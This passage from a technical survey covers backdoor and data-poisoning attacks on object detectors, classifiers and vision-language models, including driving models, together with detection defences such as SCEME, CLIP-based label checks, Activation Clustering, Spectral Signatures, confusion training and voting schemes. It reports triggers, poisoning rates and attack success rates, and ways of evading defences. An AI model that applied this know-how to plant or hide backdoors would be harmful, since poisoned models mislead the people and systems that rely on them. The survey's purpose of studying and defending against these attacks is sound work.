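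The argument supports a narrower conclusion for detectors. Poisoned labels can train a detector to assign the target class to a person wearing the trigger in some candidate boxes, but they don't reliably train it to drop "person" from all the others. Drenkow and colleagues don't say whether APL's model also drew a "person" box around someone wearing the bull's-eye.

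## Whether checking the scene would help

A person-sized teddy bear waiting for a bus would look wrong to anyone. A system could try to catch such mislabeling with a separate check on whether the detector's labels fit the scene. Developers could instead replace the detector with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words and might be expected to avoid such an absurd answer.

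### Comparing a label with its surroundings

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate check for Faster R-CNN. The check is meant to defend against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that fool a trained model, rather than against backdoors. In the paper's main example, an altered stop sign is labelled "speed limit", but the zebra crossing beside it still suggests a junction, where speed-limit signs are unusual.

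Their method, SCEME, has five steps:

1. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might contain objects and computes a list of features, *r*, for each.
2. A further network links each region to all the others and to the whole image, and uses them to update the region's features.
3. SCEME records the "gates" that controlled the update, which are lists of numbers that set how much of the old features to keep. There are two for the influence of other regions and two for the influence of the whole scene. Together with *r*, they form the region's context profile:

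$$x = [r, \gamma_{u1}, \gamma_{u2}, \gamma_{r1}, \gamma_{r2}]$$

4. For each class, an auto-encoder learns to compress the profiles of clean objects and reconstruct them.
5. In use, SCEME gives each region's profile to the auto-encoder for the label that the detector chose, and flags the region if the reconstruction error is above a threshold.

If the detector labelled someone in a bus queue "teddy bear", SCEME would use the teddy bear auto-encoder. That auto-encoder has only learned to reconstruct the profiles of real teddy bears, so it should reconstruct the person's profile badly.

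The table shows AUCs for attacks that change an object's label. The AUC is the chance that the check ranks a random altered region as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The team added the stickers to the image files rather than to real objects.

| Check | VOC, pixel changes | VOC, stickers | COCO, pixel changes | COCO, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects usually occur together | 0.675 | 0.810 | 0.605 | 0.546 |
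| Region's own features | 0.866 | 0.947 | 0.901 | 0.972 |
| Full SCEME | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.989 |

The top row comes closest to testing only whether the labels belong together, and on COCO it is little better than guessing. Most of SCEME's success comes from the region's own features. A stop sign doesn't look much like a speed-limit sign, and the auto-encoder can detect that without using any information about the junction. These features also contain some information about the surroundings, as described earlier, so the table can't fully separate appearance from context.

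Explicit context helps most when false alarms have to be rare. In a test on 1,000 altered stop signs, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of clean regions, SCEME detected 54% of the signs, while using only each region's own features detected 33%. When the threshold flagged 10% of clean regions, the rates were 93% and 91%.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% may be too high for a car. If each picture has 50 clean regions, SCEME would raise one false alarm every 20 pictures on average, or one every two seconds with a camera that takes ten pictures a second.

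### When the wrong label fits

Checking the scene helps little if the target class is plausible there. A teddy bear is odd in a bus queue but not in a child's bedroom. If an attacker relabels stop signs as "give way", the scene does little to expose the error because both signs belong at junctions.

A scene check also has less information to use when the picture contains only one object. A check on which objects occur together can't work, but SCEME can still use the object's appearance and compare overlapping regions on it. As the number of objects in a picture rose, SCEME's performance generally fell or stayed flat at first, then improved once there were enough objects to compare.

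There are other weaknesses:

- One wrong label can make a correct one look suspicious. When an attack changed the label of a horse, SCEME also flagged the person next to it, though Li and colleagues say this was rare.
- Rare classes don't provide enough examples. On COCO, the team trained auto-encoders for only the 11 classes with the most profiles, out of 80.
- Real scenes can be strange. A check that rejects unlikely objects will sometimes reject a real cow on a beach.
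- An attacker who knows about the check can often evade it, as Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *ADC*.

One part of the idea, checking how boxes overlap, suits backdoored detectors well. A rule that flags heavily overlapping boxes with different labels would catch many of the duplicate labels that Dunnett and colleagues found, and it would not require knowledge of which objects belong on a street or in a bedroom. It would miss cases where the attack fully replaced the true label, and it would raise false alarms when a child hugs a real teddy bear.

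### A check that learns from the same poisoned data

Li and colleagues did not test SCEME on backdoors, and its design has a problem if the training set is poisoned. SCEME uses the detector's own features and sorts the training profiles by the detector's labels. If a backdoored detector labels the poisoned images of people "teddy bear", their profiles go to the teddy bear auto-encoder, which then learns to treat a bus queue as a normal setting for a teddy bear.

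The number of such profiles could matter a lot. If people in bull's-eyes supplied about a tenth of the teddy bear profiles, the auto-encoder would probably learn to reconstruct them fairly well. A tenth is roughly the share of poisoned images under the target's name in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack. The detector's features might also make a person in a bull's-eye resemble a teddy bear, because the detector was trained to give both the same label.

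A developer could train a separate network on clean data to check the scene. But that network could label the object directly, and a disagreement with the detector would then be a warning even if the scene were ordinary.

### Models that can describe the scene

A vision-language model typically has an image network, a language model, and a small connecting network that turns image features into a form the language model can use. It generates an answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. For an image *I*, a question *x* and a training answer *y*, the loss is

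$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is the next word and *y<sub>&lt;t</sub>* is all the words before it. This is the cross-entropy loss again, applied to each word. If an attacker changes a training answer to "a banana is parked by the kerb", the loss is lowest when the model gives "banana" a high probability at that point. As with a classifier, no term penalizes the sentence for being absurd.

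*BackdoorVLM* tested almost exactly this. It poisoned training answers so that a trigger in the image would make the model write "banana" instead of "car". It kept clean examples about cars so that the model would learn to make the switch only when the trigger was present. The training set had 20,000 clean examples plus about 200 poisoned ones (a 1% poisoning rate) or 1,000 (5%).

At 1%, a Hello Kitty picture blended faintly into the whole image had an ASR of 70.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and 36.3% on Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model. A small noise patch, which is more like a bull's-eye, had an ASR of only 17.1% and 19.9%. Even those figures overstate the patch's effect, because the models also wrote "banana" for 11.2% and 7.9% of the test cases without it. At 5%, with every part of LLaVA-1.5 trainable, the patch had an ASR of 77.1% and the model no longer wrote "banana" without it.

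LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.7 on ordinary questions about images before this training and about 75 afterwards. The model could still describe scenes, but that didn't prevent it from adding a banana to its descriptions.

In a more extreme test, the trigger had to make the model answer as if every picture were the Mona Lisa. With the blended trigger at a poisoning rate of 1%, this worked 93.8% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 72.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. Both models have about 7 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models, so these rates may not carry over to those models.

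*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the attacker's text into the model's answers. Heatmaps of the image areas that most influenced the output highlighted both the trigger and the parts of the scene relevant to the question. Without the trigger, the heatmaps looked much like a clean model's. This is some evidence about how the backdoor and the description coexist, but heatmaps only show which pixels were influential, so they can't show whether the model compared the inserted text with the scene.

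### Driving and finding objects

Two studies planted backdoors in models that answer questions about driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, added faint reflections of objects such as bicycles and buses to front-camera pictures, at a poisoning rate of 10%. They kept the original answers but put a long, irrelevant passage before each, such as an announcement that a funny story would follow. They aimed to delay the car's decisions rather than change them.

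The attack success rate ranged from 0% to 45.79%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the passage. In one setting, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. The effect is modest, and the attack doesn't make the model mislabel anything, but it would be hard to catch with a scene check because the description of the road can still be correct.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, used a two-part trigger that combined graffiti on a wall, added with an image generator, and a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. They report an average ASR of 86.67% on the smaller version of DriveVLM and 90.00% on the larger one, across poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. The backdoor misfired in 0.19% of cases on the smaller model and never on the larger. The poisoned models also did better than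 the original on most measures of ordinary performance, so a buyer's tests would not reveal the backdoor.

These high rates are weak evidence about what graffiti could do alone. When *BackdoorVLM* combined a trigger word with an image patch in the car-to-banana attack on LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded 77.5% of the time with both, 74.2% with only the word and 0% with only the patch. A person painting graffiti also can't control which language the passengers use.

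Researchers have also attacked models that locate objects. *IAG* (2025) targets vision-language models that output an object's name and box coordinates as text, and generates a different trigger for each image. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) plants a backdoor in detectors that accept class names as text instead of using a fixed list, so a larger vocabulary doesn't prevent attacks.

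### A second model that checks the labels

The results are much better when a vision-language model checks somebody else's training set. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, used a ready-made version of CLIP to score how badly each training label fits its image:

$$S = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the image and *y* is its training label. The score is the cross-entropy loss computed with CLIP's probabilities, so a photograph of a person labeled "teddy bear" should get a high score.

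This score can't expose clean-label attacks, because their labels are correct. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists them as a weakness of label-consistency checks, and *CBV* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on vision-language models themselves. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second score, the suspect model's loss on each image after five passes through the data. The loss on poisoned images tends to fall unusually early, as the experiments on learning speed showed.

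The method flags an image as poisoned if it is among the 10% with the highest CLIP scores or the 10% with the lowest early loss. It then continues training the suspect model, simultaneously lowering the loss on images that look clean, raising the loss on the flagged images' given labels, and pushing the model's output on the flagged images towards CLIP's.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. The poisoning rate was 5% for most attacks and 50% for the clean-label ones. At 5%, at least half of the flagged images must be clean, since the method flags at least 10% of the dataset. CLIP's outputs seem to compensate for this imprecise flagging. Without them, the average ASR was still 53.5% after the extra training.

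CLIP doesn't need to be very accurate for the defence to work. When the team added noise to CLIP's output until only 7.5% of its predictions were right on a dataset with many classes, the defence still kept the ASR at or below 5%. In tests on 17 datasets, the defence failed once, on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. CLIP was 13.4% accurate on SVHN, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits, and one attack still had an ASR of 100%.

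These experiments are on classifiers. For detectors, *ClipGrader* (2025) trains CLIP to judge whether a box has the right label and is in the right place, and *AutoVDC* (2025) uses larger vision-language models to find faulty annotations. Both are meant for annotation errors in general, which include a box around a person that is labeled "teddy bear". A grader that only checks existing boxes would miss a disappearance attack, which deletes boxes.

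Asking a model to spot the trigger itself may be less reliable. In *From Detection to Correction* (2025), several vision-language models voted on whether each face image was poisoned, and they often disagreed.

### Why the checker needs different data

The ability to describe a scene doesn't protect a model that learned from poisoned answers. CLIP could help Xu and colleagues because it had learned what the classes look like from other data. It only had to recognize a person, not judge that a teddy bear in a bus queue is strange. An ordinary classifier could do the same job if it were good enough and its training data were clean. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry trained one on a small set of clean images, but it was probably too weak, since their search with it missed most of the poisoned images.

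A checker that relies on the scene could do harm by rejecting correct labels for objects that seem out of place. GPT-5's failure to report a train in an office, described earlier, suggests that a capable model may make this mistake.

*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), which presents another attack on vision-language models, suggests comparing the outputs of several image encoders while a model is in use, but doesn't test the idea. Two encoders trained on the same poisoned images could easily produce the same wrong output.

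It is also hard to be sure that a checker's training data are clean. Xu and colleagues' version of CLIP was trained on about two billion image-caption pairs from the web, and attackers can poison this kind of data too. The team therefore tested the defence using a CLIP model that had a backdoor with the same trigger and target class as the suspect model's. The defence still reduced the ASR to 0.1%, because the poisoned images could be identified from the suspect model's loss early in training. But the trigger was the simple patch from *BadNets*, which models learn very quickly. If both models had a backdoor with a trigger that is slower to learn, it might not show up in either score.

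## Finding poisoned images before and during training

A developer who suspects that a training set is poisoned has all its images and labels, and can train as many models on it as the budget allows. They may also have a small trusted set, such as a few hundred photographs they took themselves. They don't know whether any images are poisoned or, if some are, how many there are, what the trigger is or which class it targets. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, point out that the developer still has a "home field" advantage, because the attacker can't interfere after handing over the data.

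Checking images by eye is slow and may miss the trigger. At two seconds per image, it would take about 28 hours to look through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and about 25 years without a break to look through 400 million. The trigger may also look like a natural part of the picture. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used a single grey pixel on a picture of a plane, which could pass for a bit of cloud, and a brown pixel on a car, which could pass for dirt. The wrong labels are easier to see, but datasets that haven't been poisoned have wrong labels too.

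Validation on clean images doesn't detect the backdoor. If the developer takes the validation images from the suspect dataset, a backdoored model can even score higher than a clean one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 validation images are poisoned. A backdoored model gives them the attacker's label, which matches their label in the dataset, so the test counts all 100 as correct. A model without the backdoor would classify them by their actual content, which the test would count as errors, and so would score one percentage point lower.

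Most of the methods below therefore train a model on the suspect data and examine how it treats each image. Such a method is measured by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of poisoned images it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean images it flags. In a dataset of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, a method with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 3% would leave in 25 poisoned images and throw out 1,485 clean ones.

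### Activation Clustering

A poisoned model may label two images "teddy bear" for different reasons, one because it shows a teddy bear and the other because it shows a person and a bull's-eye. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the network's last hidden layer, whose values are called the image's features here. The method has five steps:

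1. Train a network on the suspect dataset as usual.
2. Run every training image through it and record the features.
3. Sort the images by class, and compress each image's features to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two groups with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

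The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class. The paper's most reliable test is to train a new model without the suspicious group and use it to label that group. Suppose the group contains 150 images labelled "speed limit", and the new model classifies 2 as speed-limit signs and 130 as stop signs. The ratio of 2 to 130 is far below the recommended cut-off of 1, so the group is probably poisoned and probably came from pictures of stop signs.

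Retraining takes time, so the team also tried two quicker tests. The first compares the sizes of the two groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller group usually held 15% of the images, compared with at least 30% in clean classes. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the two groups separate. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and no clean class scored above 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

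On MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned, the grouping was 99.97% accurate. Grouping the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs. It also did well when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class, even though k-means could have split that class by digit rather than by poison.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also repaired the model without retraining it from scratch. They gave the poisoned images their correct labels and continued training on those images alone, which took 14 passes instead of 80. Error rates that had been above 31% for every digit fell to 1.6% or less.

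These are easy datasets with a lot of poison in each target class. The traffic-sign backdoor didn't work at all when 10% or less of the class was poisoned. However, a low poisoning rate in the whole dataset can still mean a high rate in one class, as *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, shows with a formula. If the target class originally makes up a share *q* of the dataset and the attacker adds poisoned images equal to a share *p*, the poisoned share of the class is

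$$\frac{p}{q+p}$$

With ten equal classes, about 9% of the target class is poisoned when *p* = 1%, and half of it is when *p* = 10%. At 10%, the developer can no longer tell which group is poisoned by comparing their sizes.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran and colleagues also compare features within each class, but they score each image instead of splitting the class in two. They subtract the class's average features from those of each image, and find the direction *v* in which the results spread out most, known as the top singular vector. An image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

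$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\right)^2$$

*R*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the list of features for image *i*, and *R̄* is the class average. If the developer thinks there are at most *ε* poisoned images, the method deletes the 1.5*ε* highest-scoring images from each class, then retrains the model from scratch on the rest.

Suppose ten images are labeled "teddy bear", two of them are poisoned, and the network has only two features. In each row of the table, the second feature is +1 for half the images and −1 for the other half.

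| Images | Features | After subtracting the average (2, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teddy bears | (0, ±1) | (−2, ±1) | 4 |
| Four other teddy bears | (2, ±1) | (0, ±1) | 0 |
| Two people with bull's-eyes | (6, ±1) | (4, ±1) | 16 |

The squared distances from the average add up to 48 for the first feature and 10 for the second, and the two features don't vary together, so *v* points along the first. The two poisoned images tie for the highest score. With *ε* = 2, the method deletes three images: the two poisoned ones and one real teddy bear.

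The poisoned images help to reveal themselves here, because they account for 32 of the 48. If there were only a few among thousands of clean images, *v* might follow some natural difference instead, such as brown bears against white ones. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if

$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where *μ<sub>D</sub>* and *μ<sub>W</sub>* are the average features of the clean and poisoned images, *σ*² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and *ε* is now the poisoned share of the class. "Works" means that some cut-off leaves less than a share *ε* of the clean images above it and less than a share *ε* of the poisoned images below it. With *σ* = 1, the averages must be about 7.7 apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and 24.5 apart if 1% is. The condition is stricter than it needs to be. In the teddy bear example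 the squared distance is 25 and the formula asks for 30, yet the scores separate perfectly.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000. In 9 of the 16 runs in their main results, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, it missed 57 of 250, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. A model trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93% throughout.

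That worst run also had the weakest backdoor. The method can only find a trigger that the network has learned to represent strongly. This is partly reassuring, since a trigger that leaves little trace may also do little harm, but that isn't always the case. Saha and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, with 100 poisoned images among 800. They applied it to the class they knew was poisoned and flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned.

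The defender also has to guess *ε*, and the method deletes images from every class because the target class is unknown. With *ε* = 500 and ten classes, it deletes 7,500 images, nearly all of them clean.

### When poisoned and clean features overlap

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean images of the same class have visibly different features. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues argued that an attacker would struggle to prevent this difference, because the poisoned images would have to resemble the target class inside a network whose design and training the attacker doesn't control. They saw no obvious way for an attacker to do this but called for more work.

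*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirms that the features of poisoned and clean images separate for a range of earlier attacks, but presents new attacks for which they separate poorly. The features can also overlap when the attacker hasn't tried to make them overlap. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. In the 2022 paper, Qi and colleagues also report that the separation fades at low poisoning rates and varies with the dataset and the network. With one of their new attacks, the separation was much clearer in a standard network of 11.2 million weights than in a small one of 270,000.

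One defence is to analyse the features more carefully. SPECTRE, a later method built on the same idea as Spectral Signatures, found 77.8% and 90.2% of the poisoned images from two of these attacks on CIFAR-10, but none from either attack on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign images. A better defence is to stop relying on ordinary training to separate poisoned images from clean ones. Confusion training does this by making the model forget everything except the trigger, and decoupled training does it by preventing the model from learning the trigger.

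### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues start from the observation that a model used to find poison doesn't have to be any good at recognizing images. They first train a model on the suspect dataset as usual. Then they continue training it on two kinds of image at once, ordinary batches from the suspect dataset and "confusion batches" of trusted clean images with random wrong labels:

$$L = \frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda}$$

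If *λ* is 10, the wrong labels have nine times the weight of the suspect ones. The confusion batches contain images of people labelled as dogs, chairs and buses, and the labels change at every step so that the model can't memorize them. The model therefore stops associating people with the label "person". But none of the trusted images contains a bull's-eye, so nothing contradicts the link between the bull's-eye and "teddy bear".

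After this, the model gets most clean images wrong but still gives the poisoned ones the attacker's label. The method flags an image if the model's prediction matches the image's label in the dataset. In practice, the researchers repeat the process several times, each time dropping the images with the highest loss, so that poisoned images make up a growing share of what is left. They also search only the classes that seem likely to be the target.

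The trusted set can be small, from 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, and needs no labels, since the first model's predictions are good enough. Confusion training had a TPR of at least 96.0% and an FPR of at most 3.5% against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, and a TPR of at least 94.2% against nine attacks on GTSRB. Both sets of attacks included those designed to make features overlap, for which Activation Clustering found no poisoned images on either dataset. This is strong evidence that confusion training works against those particular attacks, although some of the same researchers designed both the attacks and the defence.

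The method also flagged 2.2% of the images (about 1,100) in an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10, so flagged images are not proof that anyone tampered with the data.

### Decoupled training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, blame the separation of poisoned features on the labels. In ordinary training, the wrong label pulls all the people with a bull's-eye together, away from other people. If the network never sees the labels while it learns its features, a person with a bull's-eye should end up near other people. The researchers' method trains the model in three stages:

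1. Remove all the labels and train the main part of the network by self-supervised learning. The program makes two altered copies of each picture, by cropping or changing colours for example, and trains the network to give both copies similar features.
2. Freeze those features and train only the final layers on the labels. A person labelled "teddy bear" now has a high loss, because the features say "person". Keep the half of the images with the lowest loss as credible.
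3. Fine-tune the whole network on the credible images with their labels and the other half without.

Here, a high loss suggests that an image is poisoned, whereas in Anti-Backdoor Learning, described earlier, a low loss early in training does. The signs differ because in Anti-Backdoor Learning the network learns features from the labels, including features for the trigger.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 5%, except for the clean-label attack, which poisoned 2.5% of the training set, or a quarter of the target class.

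| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, decoupled | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 100% | 0.96% | 94.92% | 92.41% |
| Blended picture | 98.25% | 1.73% | 94.14% | 92.18% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 98.64% | 0.39% | 94.29% | 91.20% |
| Clean-label | 99.19% | 0.34% | 94.82% | 91.45% |

The paper reports a loss of clean accuracy below 2 points for the attacks with wrong labels, but its results show losses of 2.5 points for the patch and 3.1 for the warp. On a subset of ImageNet, almost no accuracy was lost, and the ASR fell below 0.4% for all three attacks tested there. The method needs no trusted images, which is an advantage over confusion training.

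The first stage accounts for most of the reduction in ASR. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary training on labels and kept the other two stages, the ASR went back up to at least 98%. With self-supervised features alone, the ASR was between 5% and 12%, but clean accuracy was only about 80–82%, so the later stages mainly restore accuracy.

To test the method against an informed attacker, the team searched for a trigger, allowed to cover the entire image, that would make poisoned images cluster even without labels. It had an ASR of 99.70% with ordinary training and 1.02% with decoupled training. The team suspects that it failed because the attacker had optimized it for one trained network, while the victim's network started from different random weights. The test is weaker evidence about attacks designed to work across many networks. The paper excludes attacks on self-supervised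 learning, including Carlini and Terzis's, on the grounds that they require control over more than the data. That is wrong for Carlini and Terzis, who only added image-caption pairs, but their attack depended on captions, and the first stage of decoupled training discards the labels.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes a newer defence that lets the model learn the backdoor but confines it to a separate branch of the network. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed at 100% in that branch but dropped to 0% in the main one. Separating only the branches' features failed in every case because the final layers could still adapt to reproduce the backdoor, so the defence had to separate their predictions too.

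### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make a more general objection to all these methods in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that, without assumptions about the attack or the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. But a dataset could also contain many cats in hats by accident. Tennis balls already have a similar effect on models trained on unaltered ImageNet. Adding one to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball" whatever else the picture shows. A method that flags hats because they predict "cat" would therefore have to flag many harmless patterns as well.

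Every defence depends on an assumption and fails when an attacker breaks it. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures assume that poisoned and clean images have separate features. Other methods assume a small trigger, or assume that poisoned images don't help the model with clean ones, which a clean-label attack can violate. Confusion training assumes that the trusted images contain the natural features that predict the labels. If no trusted picture shows a cat in a hat, real cats in hats could be flagged as poisoned. Activation Clustering, in contrast, misses natural backdoors. When Tao and colleagues added natural triggers to clean images, its silhouette scores did not distinguish the resulting sets from untouched ones.

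The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues prefer, mentioned earlier, is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k)$$

where *g*(*k*) is the model's average output on images with the feature, after training on exactly *k* other images that have it. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. One more picture with sky in it changes very little.

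One defence measures a trigger's strength without requiring the trigger to be known. It trains 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimates how much each training image affects the output on every other. It then searches for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, deletes the 10% of images that appear most often in such groups and retrains the model. In each of eight experiments, the retrained model correctly labelled 83–85% of images with the trigger. In the experiment with wrong labels on 1.5% of the images, the figure was 19.9% without a defence, 19.7% with Activation Clustering, 31.0% with Spectral Signatures and 85.1% with this method.

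The results are good, but they don't show that the assumption about strength is the right one. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which assumes that poisoned images don't help with clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight experiments but much worse in one, at 71.3% against 84.7%. The assumption about strength also failed at first in an experiment with 5% poisoning. Half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data at a time fixed this, but the researchers diagnosed the problem by looking at the images they knew were poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do.

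The argument is most convincing for clean-label attacks such as the cats in hats. If an attack instead labels a person "teddy bear", a human reviewer can spot the error, and so can an image model trained on other data, such as the version of CLIP used to check labels in the previous section. This also requires an assumption, but about the soundness of the checker rather than the attacker's choice of trigger.

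### Voting by models that see different images

A certified defence limits how much any small set of images can affect a prediction, whatever the trigger looks like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into *k* parts, trains a separate classifier on each and takes a vote. It assigns each image to a part by adding up the image's pixel values and taking the remainder after division by *k*, so adding an image doesn't move the others. One added or removed image can therefore change only one vote. Altering an image can change two, because the new version may go to a different part from the original.

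If the winning class *c* has *n<sub>c</sub>* votes, the result can't change as long as the number of added and removed images is at most

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the extra 1 applies to rival classes that come earlier in the list, because they win ties. Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph of a man with a bull's-eye. "Person" gets 31 votes, "teddy bear" 12 and "dog" 7, and "person" comes first in the list. Half of 31 − 12 is 9.5, so the guarantee covers up to nine poisoned images. If nine poisoned images each turn a "person" vote into a "teddy bear" vote, "person" still wins by 22 to 21. With ten, it could lose by 21 to 22.

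*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this guarantee covers triggers as well as other poisoning, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. The developer can also calculate the guarantee from votes that poisoning may already have affected, because if the margin is large enough, neither adding nor removing up to nine poisoned images would change the answer.

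The drawback is that each classifier learns from very little data. The last column below gives the number of training images that can be added or removed with half of the test images still guaranteed to be labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy of the vote | Images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
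| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

Ordinary classifiers in the other experiments here were 86–95% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the vote is about 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate in exchange for guaranteed protection against nine poisoned images. Tsipras and colleagues planted a backdoor in the same dataset with 75 poisoned images. The vote probably protects against more than nine, because the guarantee assumes that a single poisoned image is enough to take over a classifier. If 75 poisoned images are spread over 50 parts of the training set, each part gets about one or two, which is too few to plant most of the backdoors described so far.

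Levine and Feizi get much better results when the attacker can only change labels. Each classifier can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the training set. With 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the guarantee covered 392 changed labels. This method would suit a company that takes its own photographs but hires crowd workers to label them. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who alter the images, for example by pasting in a bull's-eye.

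Later work has refined the scheme without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each image to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that both schemes are already within a constant factor of optimal, if the conjecture is true and the classifiers make the best possible use of their data. Big improvements would then have to come from models that need fewer examples. Khaddaj and colleagues are pessimistic for the related reason that many useful features occur in only a handful of images. A defence that stops a handful of images from affecting the model also stops it from learning those features.

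### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*RPP*, from February 2026, compares its own method with older ones on ten attacks. Qi and colleagues also tested eight of these attacks on CIFAR-10, and their results differ greatly from those in *RPP*. Each cell gives the TPR from Qi and colleagues, then from *RPP*.

| Attack | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
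| Patch (*BadNets*) | 100% / 97.8% | 100% / 93.1% | 100% / 93.9% |
| Blended | 65.6% / 96.4% | 91.8% / 91.8% | 100% / 95.2% |
| Trojan | 0% / 73.6% | 18.0% / 60.2% | 100% / 88.9% |
| SIG | 99.5% / 78.9% | 99.0% / 61.0% | 100% / 92.0% |
| ISSBA | 93.1% / 51.2% | 94.7% / 45.5% | 100% / 95.2% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 94.8% / 23.1% | 87.2% / 59.6% | 96.5% / 92.6% |
| Adap-Patch | 0% / 91.7% | 1.1% / 85.9% | 96.0% / 84.0% |
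| Adap-Blend | 0% / 88.0% | 51.6% / 83.6% | 96.2% / 86.7% |

Only the last two attacks were designed to make features overlap. Activation Clustering caught none of their poisoned images in one paper and about 90% in the other. Differences in the poisoning rate, dataset or network could explain this, and chance may also matter. For the blended attack, Qi and colleagues report an average of 65.6% with a standard deviation of 46.4 points over three runs, which is consistent with two runs at about 98% and one at zero.

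Confusion training is the most consistent of the three, but its results are weaker in other researchers' tests. Its FPR in *RPP* was between 4.3% and 19.6%, and it caught only 22.1% of the poisoned images from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. ASSET, another method in the comparison, caught 92.1% of the Narcissus images but only 52.9% of those from Sleeper Agent. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't use these results to choose a method with much confidence.

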